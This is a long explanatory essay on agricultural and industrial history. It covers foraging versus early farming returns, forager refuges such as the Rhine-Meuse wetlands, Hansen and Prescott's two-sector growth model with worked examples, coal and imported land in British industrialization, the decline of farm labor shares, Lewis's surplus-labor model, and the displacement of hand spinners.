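In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, Bowles (2011) tested whether farming was an easier way to get food, which would be the obvious explanation for its success. Bowles compared the food energy that foragers and farmers get from an hour of work. The figures come mostly from recent foragers and from recent farmers who used hand tools and had plenty of land. Bowles counted the work of grinding and husking grain, and of growing the grain that farmers kept for seed or lost in storage.

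Cultivation yielded 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work, 63 percent of the 1,662 from foraging. When Bowles adjusted for the wait until harvest and the risk of relying on one or two crops, the ratio fell to 58 percent.

The sample is small and the foragers' returns vary widely. The difference between the two groups is clear in one statistical test but falls just short of statistical significance in another. But most of the likely errors favor farming. Unlike the first farmers, recent farmers have metal tools and much better crops. In the last seven centuries alone, the grain harvested from each seed sown has at least quadrupled. Bowles also argues that recent foragers live on poorer land than early ones did. That is less certain, because Cunningham and colleagues found foragers' habitats no less productive than farmers'. But Bowles's main concern is the loss of coasts and riverbanks with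 plenty of fish and game, which a general measure of productivity could easily miss.

Farming's clear advantage was that it produced more food from the same land. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis for the Adoption of Farming* gives a simple formula for land per person:

a = E_d / (E_s Q)

E_d is the energy a person needs, E_s is the energy that a square kilometer yields as food, and Q is how effectively people find that food. A wheat field has a much higher E_s than a forest where most plants are inedible. The formula doesn't include hours of work, so farming can reduce the land each person needs even when each meal takes more work to get.

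Suppose a valley feeds 100 foragers who each spend four hours a day getting food. At Bowles's ratio, a farmer needs more than six hours to get the same amount of energy. But if farming feeds five times as many people per hectare, which is near the low end of the range for early farmers in southeastern Europe, the valley can hold 500 farmers. In the competition model, this higher density appears as a higher K_F, which makes it harder for foragers to survive.

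This doesn't explain why any forager would start to farm. The first steps may have been small. Bowles notes that people who planted a few seeds could give up their least rewarding foraging, such as gathering in a poor patch, so a little farming could be worthwhile even if foraging was better on average. *Spread of the cycles* adds that foraging becomes less rewarding as a region fills with people, while early farmers with spare land could keep clearing new fields for about the same return. Some farming becomes worthwhile above a certain population density, and people can give it up again if density falls below that level.

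The same reasoning makes it harder to explain why people began farming full-time. By then they would have been giving up their best hunting and gathering to work their worst fields. Bowles's answer is that only a few groups needed to switch for farming to spread. Settled mothers could raise more children more easily because they didn't have to carry small ones from camp to camp, and farmers with grain and animals to protect had reason to invest in weapons. Such groups could grow and push their neighbors out. In the Santa Fe Institute (2011) announcement, Bowles likewise attributes farming's early success to social, military and demographic advantages. The calorie figures are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

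Maize arrived in the American Southwest about 3,800 years ago, but lasting communities that depended on it appeared only about 1,500 years ago, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Agriculture Didn't Plow Under the Hunters*, a short comment by an archaeologist. For the 2,300 years in between, people planted maize when drought reduced the wild seeds they stored for winter, and stopped when the rains came back. Eventually the population grew so large that people had nowhere left to forage, and they had to keep farming even in wet years.

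### Land that farmers couldn't use

Foragers lasted longest where crops wouldn't grow. Svizzero and Tisdell point to the Arctic and to deserts without water for irrigation, such as central Australia and parts of the western United States. In parts of Africa, the tsetse fly, which carries cattle disease, kept herders out. Foragers in such places were safe from farmers as long as farmers had no crop, animal or technique that worked there.

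Foragers also held good farmland into modern times, so poor land can't be the whole explanation. Some had a comfortable living and saw no reason to change. A !Kung man in southern Africa, whose neighbors farmed, reportedly asked an anthropologist, "Why should we plant when there are so many mongongo nuts in the world?" Svizzero and Tisdell argue that customs mattered too. A farmer must work for months before harvest, which makes little sense where everybody may claim a share of the food. But sharing rules can't protect a territory from outsiders who don't follow them, so they probably better explain why foragers were slow to take up farming than how they kept their land.

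The wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse, mainly in today's Netherlands and Belgium, are the best-documented European refuge. Farmers settled the fertile soils to the south around 5500 BC, while people in the wetlands lived on dunes and riverbanks, where they hunted, fished and gathered, and later also raised some crops and animals. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, analyzed the DNA of 112 people who lived in the wider area between 8500 and 1700 BC. The wetland communities kept about half forager ancestry until about 2500 BC, some 3,000 years longer than in most of Europe. In other parts of western and central Europe where people farmed, forager ancestry generally fell below 30 percent.

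The other half came mainly through women. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and Olalde and colleagues found only types typical of European foragers among 43 men from the period. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, was of a farming type in 50 of 71 people. Most likely, women from farming communities joined the wetland groups and brought knowledge of crops and animals.

The people of these wetlands had a great deal of forager ancestry, but they combined wild food with farming for well over a thousand years. Around 3000 BC they began to use a simple plow and to farm more intensively, yet their ancestry hardly changed for several more centuries. The wetlands protected the population and, for a long time, its mixed way of life.

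The protection did not last. After 2500 BC, people who used a style of pottery called Bell Beaker spread through the area. Earlier wetland people contributed only 13 to 18 percent of their ancestry. The rest came from outside, much of it ultimately from herders of the eastern European steppe. Olalde and colleagues don't know what set off the migration. The newcomers lived mainly by farming, but they did some hunting and settled in the same river valleys and dunes, so they either already knew this kind of land or learned from the people who lived there.

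### Trade with farmers

Foragers who lived near farmers could also make a living by trading with them, as the Hadza and Mbuti do. The Mlabri of Thailand and Laos, a group of about 300 people, have done so for some 600 years, according to Svizzero and Tisdell. In the competition model, such trade can make foragers more likely to survive in the long term, either by raising their growth rate or by reducing the harm farmers do to them.

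Trade can also make foragers dependent. Svizzero argues that this happened to the Ertebølle people, Denmark's last foragers. They supplied raw materials to farmers farther south in return for food. In Svizzero's account, over many generations they had to give more and more goods for the same amount of food, until most had to take up farming themselves.

The DNA is strong evidence against this explanation for Denmark. If most of the Ertebølle people had turned to farming, the first Danish farmers should have descended largely from them, but very few did. Although trade may have weakened the Ertebølle people before the farmers moved in, it can't have been the main way farming reached Denmark.

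### Farmers who went back to foraging

Some recent foragers descend from farmers. The Mlabri are probably an example. Genetic evidence suggests that a small group from a farming population founded them 500 to 1,000 years ago, though researchers still dispute this. Polynesian settlers on the Chatham Islands and New Zealand's South Island gave up farming because their tropical crops wouldn't grow there and the sea was full of food. The Punan of Borneo also went back to hunting and gathering.

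Others switched back and forth. The Fremont people, who lived in and around Utah from about 2,100 to 500 years ago, included full-time farmers, full-time foragers and people who switched between the two with the seasons. Maize farming there eventually ended. Such mixtures could last a very long time, but Svizzero and Tisdell think that most societies eventually moved toward one way of life or the other, partly because foragers need to travel when farmers need to stay with their crops. Mixed economies were most stable where the environment made it hard to farm more intensively.

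The shift away from foraging was largely irreversible over the long run, but the ArchaeoGLOBE Project found local reversals in many regions. As farmers filled more of the land, fewer people could return to foraging, because it required far more land than farming, and a family that gave up its fields had to find land nobody else was using.

Some people returned to foraging to escape governments. Most scholars now think that the Mikea of Madagascar moved into the forest under pressure from a neighboring kingdom or from French colonial rule. In South America, many groups took up mobile hunting and gathering after the European conquest, when colonists could more easily exploit people who stayed beside their fields.

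## Why could industry grow without taking the farmers' land?

Farmers who settled a river valley needed the same ground that foragers hunted on, but a cotton mill needs only a few acres. A well-known economic model of how industry grew up among farmers, from Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (1998), starts from this difference. In the model, an economy makes a single good in two ways, and only the older way uses land.

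### One good and two technologies

Hansen and Prescott call the older technology Malthus and the newer one Solow, after the economist Robert Solow, whose theory of growth has no land in it. The first stands for family farms and the second for factories. Their outputs are

Farms: Y_M = γ_M^t K_M^φ N_M^μ T^(1−φ−μ)

Factories: Y_S = γ_S^t K_S^θ N_S^(1−θ)

K is capital, N is labor, T is land, the fixed factor, and t is the time period. Productivity grows by the factors γ_M and γ_S, both above 1, in each period. The exponents are the shares of income that go to each input under competition. Workers and capital move freely, so the wage, w, and the return on capital, r, are the same on farms and in factories. Land has no use outside farming.

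With these prices, the cheapest way to make one unit of the good in a factory costs (r/θ)^θ (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ) / γ_S^t. The good sells for 1, so factories open when

γ_S^t > (r/θ)^θ (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

While there are only farms, the economy is Malthusian, and the wage w and the rental rate of capital r stay constant. Factory productivity keeps rising, so it eventually becomes high enough for factories to be profitable. Hansen and Prescott conclude that the industrial revolution was inevitable, although they allow that bad policy could delay it. But they largely assume this conclusion, because factory productivity in their simulation grows by half every generation, even through the centuries when no factory exists and nobody could have been improving one.

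The farms stay open too. After paying for labor and capital, farmers on one unit of land have this much left:

(1−φ−μ) [γ_M^t (φ/r)^φ (μ/w)^μ]^(1/(1−φ−μ))

Landowners receive the farm output left after wages as rent. A higher wage reduces this rent, but no wage, however high, reduces it to zero, so some farming is always profitable.

In this model, farming survives however high the factory wage rises, for two reasons. Landowners have no other tenants, so they accept whatever rent the farmers can afford. The formula also puts no upper limit on what one more worker adds when very few people work a great deal of land. This second assumption is unrealistic, because one person with hand tools can tend only a limited number of fields. If there were a limit on what a farm worker could add, farming would end once the factory wage passed it.

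### A version small enough to work by hand

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, use a simpler model of the same kind, in which farms need only land and labor and factories need only labor. Let the land share be one third. Farm output is then A N^(2/3), where A reflects both farming technology and the fixed amount of land, and one more farm worker adds (2/3) A N^(−1/3). A factory worker produces B, however many others there are, and earns B. Workers leave the farms until the last one remaining adds as much there as in a factory:

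(2/3) A N^(−1/3) = B, so N = (2A / 3B)^3

If B doubles and A does not change, farm labor falls to one eighth of its previous level. Each further doubling of B cuts it by the same proportion, so it never reaches zero. If A and B both double, farm labor stays the same.

In a region with 1,000 workers and A = 15, factories start to pay when a factory worker can produce more than 1 unit.

| Output per factory worker (also the wage) | Farm workers | Farm output | Rent on all the land | Total output |
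|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 125 | 375 | 125 | 2,125 |
| 4 | 16 | 94 | 31 | 4,031 |
| 8 | 2 | 23 | 8 | 8,008 |

In the last row, farming employs 0.2 percent of the workers and makes 0.3 percent of the output, but it still has all the land it started with. Workers earn eight times as much as before, while landowners' rent has fallen by more than 98 percent because hardly anyone is left to farm their land.

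The formula for N does not include the region's total population. If the number of workers in the second row doubled, all the extra workers would go to the factories and the wage would stay at 2. Without factories, the same doubling would lower the wage by about a fifth. This is how industry breaks the Malthusian pattern in both models.

Workers leave farming more slowly when the land share is larger. At a land share of one half, each doubling of B cuts farm labor to a quarter of its previous level instead of an eighth, because each worker who leaves does more to raise what the remaining workers can add.

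### Too fast a decline

Hansen and Prescott's full model uses periods of 35 years, about a generation. Farm income goes 60 percent to labor, 30 percent to land and 10 percent to capital, while factory income goes 60 percent to labor and 40 percent to capital. They had no good data on these shares for the early period, so the figure for land is partly a guess. Farm productivity grows by 3.2 percent per period, enough to support the population growth of about 0.3 percent a year that they found for the years before 1800. Factory productivity grows by 51.8 percent per period, which eventually raises output per person by about 2 percent a year.

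In the simulation, farming has less than 1 percent of the economy's capital and labor three generations after the first factories open.

Hansen and Prescott compare the model with English history. Real wages were about the same in 1264 as in the late 18th century, and in between they rose only when there were fewer people. From 1410 to 1510, after the plague, the population was about a third below its trend and wages were more than 50 percent above normal. But between 1780 and 1989, output per hour of work rose 22-fold even as the population grew fivefold.

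For land, their evidence is the value of US farmland compared with a year's GDP.

| Year | Value of US farmland as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1870 | 88% |
| 1900 | 78% |
| 1929 | 37% |
| 1950 | 20% |
| 1990 | 9% |

They think the 1990 figure would have been below 5 percent without farm subsidies. The decline is large and in the direction the model predicts, but it doesn't favor this model over others. People spend a smaller part of their income on food as they get richer, so a model in which food was a separate good would also predict that the value of farmland would fall relative to GDP. The timing also fits the model a little poorly, because the ratio hardly fell between 1870 and 1900, when American industry was growing quickly.

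Farm employment has declined more slowly in reality than in the simulation. Farming's share of the workforce has to shrink by more than 4 percent a year to fall below 1 percent in three generations. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke estimate a decline of about 3 percent a year in the United States and 2 percent in Britain, using data since the Second World War.

The model's simplicity probably explains much of the difference. Its workers can move at no cost, so they leave the land as soon as a factory offers slightly more. And because there is only one good, factory output can in effect serve as food. In the worked example, farm output drops from 1,500 units to 23 without anyone going hungry.

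In *Modernization of Agriculture and Long-Term Growth*, Yang and Zhu (2013) treat food as a separate good that each person needs in a fixed amount, which changes the result. Suppose the 1,000 workers in the example need 1,215 units of food in total. Growing it on the same fields takes 729 workers, whether a factory worker produces two units of goods or eight. Better factories therefore make cloth and pots cheaper without reducing the number of farmers needed.

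In Yang and Zhu's model, industry can release farm workers only by changing how farming is done. When factory goods become cheap enough, farmers start to buy machines and fertilizer, each farmer feeds more people, and others can leave farming. Yang and Zhu point out that in England around 1820, the price of industrial goods relative to farm goods stopped falling after more than a century of decline, farms began to adopt machinery, and income per person began its lasting rise. In their model, the price levels off at that point because farmers' new demand for factory goods offsets the effect of better factories.

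Three changes at about the same date in one country can't prove the mechanism, but the basic criticism of Hansen and Prescott is sound, because even an industry that needs no land needs farmers to feed its workers. Yang and Zhu's version also gives farmers more reason to welcome factories, which in Hansen and Prescott's model only draw workers away from farming.

### Coal in place of woodland

Factories take up little land, but before coal, supplying their energy would have required a great deal. Heat came from wood, and most mechanical work came from people and animals that ate what the land grew. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2010) converts England's coal into the area of woodland that could supply the same heat every year. The 2.2 million tons mined around 1700 were equivalent to 2 or 3 million acres (about 0.8 to 1.2 million hectares). By 1800 the figure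 was 11 million acres (about 4.5 million hectares), more than a third of the country.

London had perhaps half a million people in the late 17th century, and heating it with wood would have required about 1,250 square miles of woodland, plus land to feed the horses that hauled the wood. Its coal came from Tyneside by sea, so horses had to pull it only to the ship and from the dock. A coal mine takes up very little ground, and one mine could produce tens of thousands of tons a year.

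Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018), in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*, think Wrigley's acreages are too low. Wrigley assumed an acre of woodland yields 2 tons of dry wood a year, almost double what British broadleaf woods produce today. They use 0.85 to 1.2 tons. They also assume it takes 3.5 tons of wood to replace a ton of coal, while Wrigley's totals imply about 2. With their numbers, replacing England's coal output in 1800 with wood would have required 33 to 46 million acres of woodland, more than England's total land area of 32 million acres.

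Without coal, nobody would have planted woods on that scale. People would have heated fewer rooms, fired fewer bricks and made less iron. Wrigley's *The Path to Sustained Growth* argues that a year's plant growth could never have supplied enough energy for railways or for large-scale iron and steel production. Coal freed far less land than those acreages, which are best read as a measure of how much industry it made possible. Wrigley's energy figures for England and Wales show the difference.

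| Energy used, in petajoules a year | 1560s | 1700–09 | 1750–59 | 1800–09 | 1850–59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 23 | 19 | 2 (1840s) |
| Fodder for working animals | 21 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 50 |
| Food for people | 15 | 27 | 30 | 42 | 68 |

Firewood use barely changed for two centuries while coal use grew twentyfold. Firewood use then fell by about 20 petajoules between the 1750s and the 1840s. At Wrigley's yields, growing that much firewood would take roughly 650,000 acres, a small fraction of 11 million acres.

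Working animals ate more than twice as much fodder in the 1850s as in the 1560s, partly because horses pulled the wagons and canal barges that industry depended on. At first coal could supply only heat. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine turned heat into motion in the early 18th century, but it burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at the mines, where it pumped out water. Steam engines became common in other industries only in the 19th century. So coal returned little land to farmers, but it let industry grow enormously without taking more of their land to grow wood, or to grow fodder for the animals that would have hauled it.

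Farmers had already taken over most of the woodland by the Domesday survey of 1086, when only about 15 percent of England and Wales was still wooded. Campop (2025), a Cambridge research group that studies population history, doubts that the country ever had a general "timber famine". It says that people later cleared woods because landowners earned more by renting the land to farmers, and that much firewood came from hedgerows. But firewood did become more expensive in London. Wrigley cites one Westminster buyer who paid over 80 percent more for a bundle in the 1610s than in the 1580s, while the price of coal hardly changed. Without coal, the price of wood would presumably have kept rising until landowners turned some fields back into woods, and industry would then have been competing with farmers for land.

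### Fields in other countries

Coal could not replace cotton, wool, timber or wheat, which all came from the land. Mills needed fiber and their workers needed bread, so there is a serious objection to any model in which factories use no land.

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* that Britain overcame its shortage of land partly by drawing on land overseas. He estimated that Britain would have needed 25 to 30 million acres to replace its imports of cotton, sugar and timber in the early 19th century, equal to perhaps half of the country's usable land. For cotton, he counted the pasture Britain would have needed to produce wool instead, which takes about twenty times as much land per ton as cotton. Theodoridis and colleagues count the fields that grew the cotton. They find that Britain's raw cotton imports in 1832 took only 1.3 to 1.9 million acres. Britain also exported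 much of that cotton again as yarn and cloth.

They then did the same for other traded goods. They also converted Britain's coal exports, including the coal used to make exports such as iron, into an equivalent area of woodland.

| Year | Land used for Britain's net imports (million acres) | Woodland equivalent of its net coal exports (million acres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 15–17 | 6–9 |
| 1849 | 20–24 | 28–39 |
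| 1870 | 41–63 | 95–133 |
| 1907 | 127–187 | 254–359 |

Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that Britain was a net exporter of land from 1849 onward. That is true in their units, but they count mostly real fields and pastures as imports, while for exports they count the woodland that would have been needed to grow as much fuel as British coal provided. The coal may have saved its buyers from having to grow fuel, but it didn't return sheep pastures to the people who had lived on them.

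The 1832 figure for imports is also partly hypothetical. Most of it is land for potash, an alkali from wood ash that manufacturers used to make soap and bleach cloth. North American settlers made potash from trees they were already clearing for farms. Theodoridis and colleagues count the forest that would have been needed to supply the ash indefinitely, which is far more than the settlers cleared in a year. Excluding potash, net imports in 1832 used only about 2 million acres.

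By 1907 Britain's imports used at least 127 million acres of foreign land, more than twice the area of Great Britain. Wool took the most, at 52 to 104 million acres, followed by wheat at about 15 million and timber at 11 to 13 million. Even with potash included, the land used for these imports grew roughly eight to eleven times between 1832 and 1907, while British GDP grew about fivefold, so Britain was using more foreign land per unit of output in 1907 than in 1832.

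Industry did therefore increase the demand for land, as the objection says, but it did so by buying farmers' crops. Mill owners wanted cotton from the fields, not sites for their mills, and their purchases allowed the farmers and planters who grew it to pay more for land. Farming as a whole gained land because industry grew. Much of that land was taken from people outside both economies. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that nearly all the frontier expansion of the European empires involved large-scale seizure of land from native peoples.

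British demand may also help explain why American farmland kept so much of its value until 1900. Even in 1907, the United States supplied nearly three quarters of Britain's raw cotton and about a fifth of its imported wheat.

### No rival bidder for farmland

Hansen and Prescott's result depends most on the assumption that the newer sector does not bid for land. In the worked example, farmers can afford a total rent of 500/B² for all the land in the region, where B is the number of units a factory worker produces. When B is 8, this rent is slightly less than one worker's wage. The two remaining farm workers still have the whole region because nobody else wants the land. If another user offered a rent of 20 for it, farming would end as soon as B passed 5, and at higher values of B a smaller offer would be enough to displace the farmers.

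Industry in the 19th century took little land from farmers. Mines, mills and railways occupied far less ground than farms, and because they burned coal, they didn't need woodland for fuel. The land that grew their raw materials stayed in farming.

People will pay more for food when it becomes scarce, which gives real farmers a protection that the model leaves out. In the model, the price of land eventually falls toward zero, but US farm real estate averaged $4,500 an acre in 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026). That was 44 percent more than in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. Powell (2026), writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, reports that demand from outside farming, including energy projects, housing and other development, is adding to the pressure on farmland in some areas. Farmers can keep land from such buyers only as long as the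 people who eat their crops can pay enough for the food.

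## How long did farm work and hand work last beside industry?

Most people left farm work, though the land stayed in farming. In South Korea, farm workers fell from half the workforce to a tenth in about 30 years. In England, the same decline took more than two centuries and began long before the first factories.

In *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain*, Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011) estimated the farm workforce from tax rolls, military surveys, lists of families by occupation, and censuses.

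| Year | Farming's share of the workforce | Farm workers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1381 | 59.8% | 0.63 (England) |
| 1522 | 58.1% | 0.55 (England) |
| 1700 | 37.6% | 1.03 (Great Britain) |
| 1759 | 36.0% | 1.19 (Great Britain) |
| 1801 | 30.8% | 1.43 (Great Britain) |
| 1851 | 23.5% | 1.54 (Great Britain) |
| 1871 | 16.9% | – |

The figures in the early rows are rough estimates. The 1522 share comes from only three districts, and for every year before 1851 Broadberry and colleagues assumed that women did 30 percent of all work. The economic historian Gregory Clark puts most of the decline after 1800, partly because he uses a share of 42 percent for 1817. Broadberry and colleagues reply that this figure covers only men and includes miners, and that the correct share is about 31 percent.

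Many of the people who left farming in the 17th century went into hand trades such as weaving, shoemaking, carpentry and smithing, in which few workers used any power beyond their own muscles. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, estimates that the share of men who made physical goods, including buildings, rose from 30 percent in 1601 to 43 percent in 1701. The share then hardly changed until after 1900. Broadberry and colleagues give a lower figure for 1700, 34 percent, but they also find that much of the move out of farming came before then.

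English factories drew many of their workers from workshops and cottages, or put the people there out of work, whereas factories in Hansen and Prescott's model draw their workers from farms. Industry in England therefore grew up beside both older farm work and older hand work, and the hand workers faced much more direct competition.

### From half the workforce to a tenth

If England's farm share fell steadily between the 1522 and 1700 figures, it reached one half in about 1590. But Broadberry and colleagues also accept an estimate from wills that it was still 59 percent in the 1650s, which would move the date to about 1675. The share probably fell to a tenth in the 1890s, since Vision of Britain, a website of historical statistics, gives 12 percent for 1881 and 5 percent for 1951.

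American censuses show that farming employed half of all workers in about 1880 and a tenth in the mid-1950s. *The wage transition in developed countries and its implications for China* (Baaquie, Roehner and Wang, 2016) puts the American share at 41 percent in 1900 and 4.4 percent in 1970. In South Korea, labor surveys show that the share fell from about half in 1970 to a tenth in 2001.

| Place | About half | About a tenth | Years between | Number of farm workers peaked |
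|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1590–1675 | 1890s | about 220–300 | about 1851 |
| United States | 1880 | mid-1950s | about 75 | about 1910 |
| South Korea | 1970 | 2001 | about 30 | mid-1970s |
| World | about 1980 | not yet | – | around 2000 |

Countries that industrialized later probably moved faster because they could buy machines, fertilizer and crop varieties that earlier ones had to invent, and could sell factory goods to countries that were already rich. England's figures also leave out the work of the foreign farmers who grew more and more of Britain's food after Parliament repealed the duties on imported grain in 1846.

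The world as a whole can't import food. Farming employed 44 percent of the world's workers in 1991 and 40 percent in 2000, according to International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates in IndexMundi's *World* series. By 2023 the share was 26.1 percent, or 916 million people, according to FAO's *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025). It will reach a tenth around 2050 if it keeps falling by about 0.6 percentage points a year, or in the 2070s if it keeps shrinking by about 1.9 percent a year. Even the later date may be too early, because the pace at which workers move between sectors has halved over the last two decades, according to Drishti IAS's summary of a 2026 ILO report.

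These averages combine places at very different stages of the change. Farming employed 46 percent of workers in Africa in 2023 and 5 percent in Europe. In Burundi it employed 85.9 percent in 2021, according to FAO's *Employment indicators 2000–2021* (2023). In the United States it employs about 1.5 percent, according to World Bank figures in HistorySaid's *United States Agriculture Employment*.

### More farmers, but a smaller share

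Between 1700 and 1851, farming's share of British workers fell by more than a third while the number of farm workers rose by half. The arithmetic is simple:

farm workers = population × home-grown food per person / output per farm worker

By Broadberry and colleagues' figures, the population grew 3.3-fold over those years and output per farm worker grew 2.3-fold. Farm output per head of population rose by only 3 or 4 percent. The number of farm workers rose because the population grew faster than output per worker. It could fall only once output per worker, helped by imported food, grew faster than the population.

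England's farm workforce peaked around the middle of the 19th century and was larger in 1851 than when farming employed most of the country. A written answer in the UK Parliament (1931) lists 1,709,905 farm workers in England and Wales in 1851, including some retired people, and 1,652,658 in 1861. UK Parliament records show 1,254,000 still at work in 1921, and Vision of Britain puts the number at about a million in 1951. Machines then halved it in 20 years, and 0.2 million were left by 2011, according to Farming News' *Less than 1% of working population in agriculture and fishing*.

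FAO's *Employment indicators 2000–2021* (2022) puts the world's farm workforce at about a billion in 2000 and 866 million in 2021. The 2023 figure of 916 million comes from revised data, so it doesn't show that the workforce has started to grow again. It is still about one and a half times the world's population in 1700, which was some 600 million. China accounts for most of the recent decline. It lost 169 million farm workers between 2000 and 2019, while India lost 23 million, according to FAO figures reported by Opportimes (2025). Africa's farm workforce grew to 224 million, even though its share of African employment fell.

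Farming also gained land. The world had roughly 300 to 400 million hectares of cropland in 1700, according to reconstructions of past land use, and has about 1.5 billion today. Population grew faster, about thirteenfold, so cropland per person fell by well over half.

Small family farms have survived industry very well in number, but they hold little of the land. Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini (2021), in *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?*, counted more than 608 million farms. About 84 percent were smaller than two hectares, and together these had only about 12 percent of the farmland.

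### Why people left the fields

Yang and Zhu's model partly explains why farm work declined. People can eat only so much, so the more each farmer grows, the fewer farmers a country needs.

Britain before 1851 fits this explanation only partly. As it predicts, home-grown food per person hardly rose while output per worker across the economy nearly tripled. But farm goods also became much more expensive relative to industrial goods, and they should have become cheaper if people had had enough to eat. British farms were struggling to keep up with a growing population, and many families would have eaten more if they could have afforded it. Limited appetite probably mattered more later, when incomes were higher and food was cheap.

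Higher pay elsewhere also drew people away from farming. According to an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, weaving paid so well in the late 18th century that farm laborers left their jobs for it, and farmers had to raise wages to keep their workers. But Broadberry and colleagues estimate that income per farm worker rose from 69 percent of the national average in 1700 to almost exactly the average in 1801, when income per industrial worker was 84 percent. These figures include rent and profit, so they are a poor guide to a plowman's wages, but they suggest that not everybody had reason to leave farming.

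In the United States, wages rose about 2 percent a year while farming's share fell. Baaquie and colleagues find that wages were about 59 percent higher each time the farm share halved, and that the two series are almost perfectly correlated. They warn that this doesn't show one caused the other. Any two series that moved steadily in opposite directions through the 20th century would have correlated about as well.

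### Lewis's model of surplus labor

The economist W. Arthur Lewis gave a different explanation of how industry gets its workers in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954). He described a poor country with a small capitalist sector and a large traditional one, mostly family farms but also petty traders, servants and casual workers. The traditional sector has more people than it needs, so factories can hire for decades without raising wages.

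Suppose ten relatives grow 100 sacks of grain and share it equally, so each gets 10. The plot is so crowded that if one of them left, the harvest would fall by only 2 sacks. A profit-seeking employer would not pay that person 10 sacks, but the family does. A factory must therefore offer more than 10 to attract anyone. Lewis thought factory wages were usually at least 30 percent higher than what people got on the farm, to cover the costs of city life and the trouble of moving.

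Let factory output be K^θ N^(1−θ), where K is capital, N is labor and θ is the share of factory income that goes to capital. If the factory wage is fixed at w, owners hire until one more worker adds exactly w. That gives

N = K [(1−θ)/w]^(1/θ)

When capital doubles, employment, output and profits all double, but the wage stays the same. Owners reinvest their profits and hire more workers. Profits rise as a share of national income because the sector that earns them is growing. This continues until the farms have no more workers to spare. After this "Lewis turning point", factories must compete for labor, and wages rise.

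The model depends on whether the harvest falls when a relative leaves. Here it falls from 100 sacks to 98, while the relative who left still needs 10. Each departure makes food a little scarcer, and if nothing else changes, food prices rise and factory wages have to rise with them. If the harvest stayed at 100, factories could grow without this problem. Sen (1966), in *Peasants and Dualism with or without Surplus Labor*, pointed out that the harvest may not fall even if every hour of work adds to it, because the relatives who stay can work longer.

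In *Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964), Theodore Schultz used the influenza epidemic of 1918–19 to test whether India had surplus farm labor, meaning workers who added nothing to production. He estimated that the epidemic killed about 8 percent of the farm workforce. If at least that many workers had been surplus, farmers should have planted as much land as before, but they planted about 4 percent less in 1919–20 than in 1916–17. This is decent evidence against a large surplus, but it isn't conclusive, because an epidemic can kill a whole household and spare the next, whereas a family that sends one son to the city can plan around his absence.

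A wide gap in output per worker between sectors is better evidence for Lewis. Farming has produced about 4 percent of world GDP since 2000, according to Vision IAS's *Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) Released 'Statistical Yearbook 2024'* (2024). With 26 percent of workers on farms, the average worker in other sectors produces about eight times as much as the average farm worker. Much of this gap exists because farm workers live mainly in poor countries, where other workers produce less too, so the gap overstates what a person would gain by moving to the nearest town.

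The evidence from wages is mixed. In the United States, wages were already rising when two fifths of workers were on farms, and land was plentiful, so Lewis's model never described the country well. In China, average wages doubled about every 8.4 years from 1990 to 2015, according to Baaquie and colleagues, although farming still employed half of all workers for the first part of that period. But that average is a poor test of Lewis's prediction, because it includes protected city jobs and his prediction concerns the pay of migrants from the countryside. Cai Fang, a Chinese economist, dates the turning point to about 2004, when coastal factories began to report worker shortages.

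Britain may be the best case for Lewis's model. Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, found that between 1800 and 1840 output per worker rose by 37 percent and the profit rate doubled while real wages stagnated, roughly as the model predicts. But Britain's spare workers came in large part from hand trades that machines had just destroyed, which fits the model less well than if they had come from crowded family farms.

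### The end of hand spinning

Before cotton, wool or flax can become cloth, someone must spin it into yarn. Around 1770, spinning was probably Britain's largest occupation outside farming. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that it employed about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the population. Nearly all were women and children, who worked at home and could stop spinning when a farmer needed help with the harvest.

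Machines then quickly reduced the labor needed to make yarn. In the early 18th century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 power-assisted mules needed 300.

No plausible pay cut could have saved the hand spinners' jobs. To match the labor cost of the 1795 machines, they would have had to work for less than a hundredth of a mill worker's hourly wage. Humphries and Schneider began studying hand spinners' pay because other researchers had argued that expensive labor made the machines profitable. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), they found that spinners earned little and that their pay hadn't risen much before the machines came. If they are right, low wages did not protect the spinners from being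 replaced.

The change took longer in wool and flax, which were harder to spin by machine. People in some places noticed little change at first. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that at Kendal in 1791 complaints about the machines soon died down, but that at Pucklechurch less skilled spinners were losing their work and the others had to spin finer thread, doing more work for the same money.

Schneider traced what happened to the women by comparing travelers' surveys from about 1770 and 1797 with 1,563 parishes' answers to an 1834 government inquiry into poor relief. By then, 34 percent of the parishes had little or irregular work for women and 14 percent had none. Of the places that appear in both the 1770 and 1834 sources, more than 40 percent had spinning in 1770, and none reported it in 1834. Only one of these places was short of work for women in 1770, but half had only little or irregular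 work for them in 1834.

The new mills couldn't have employed most of these women. Less than 1 percent of the population worked in textile factories in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. The mills were also often far away. Shaw-Taylor shows that large parts of southern and eastern England lost industrial work in the 18th century as textiles moved to the coalfields of the north.

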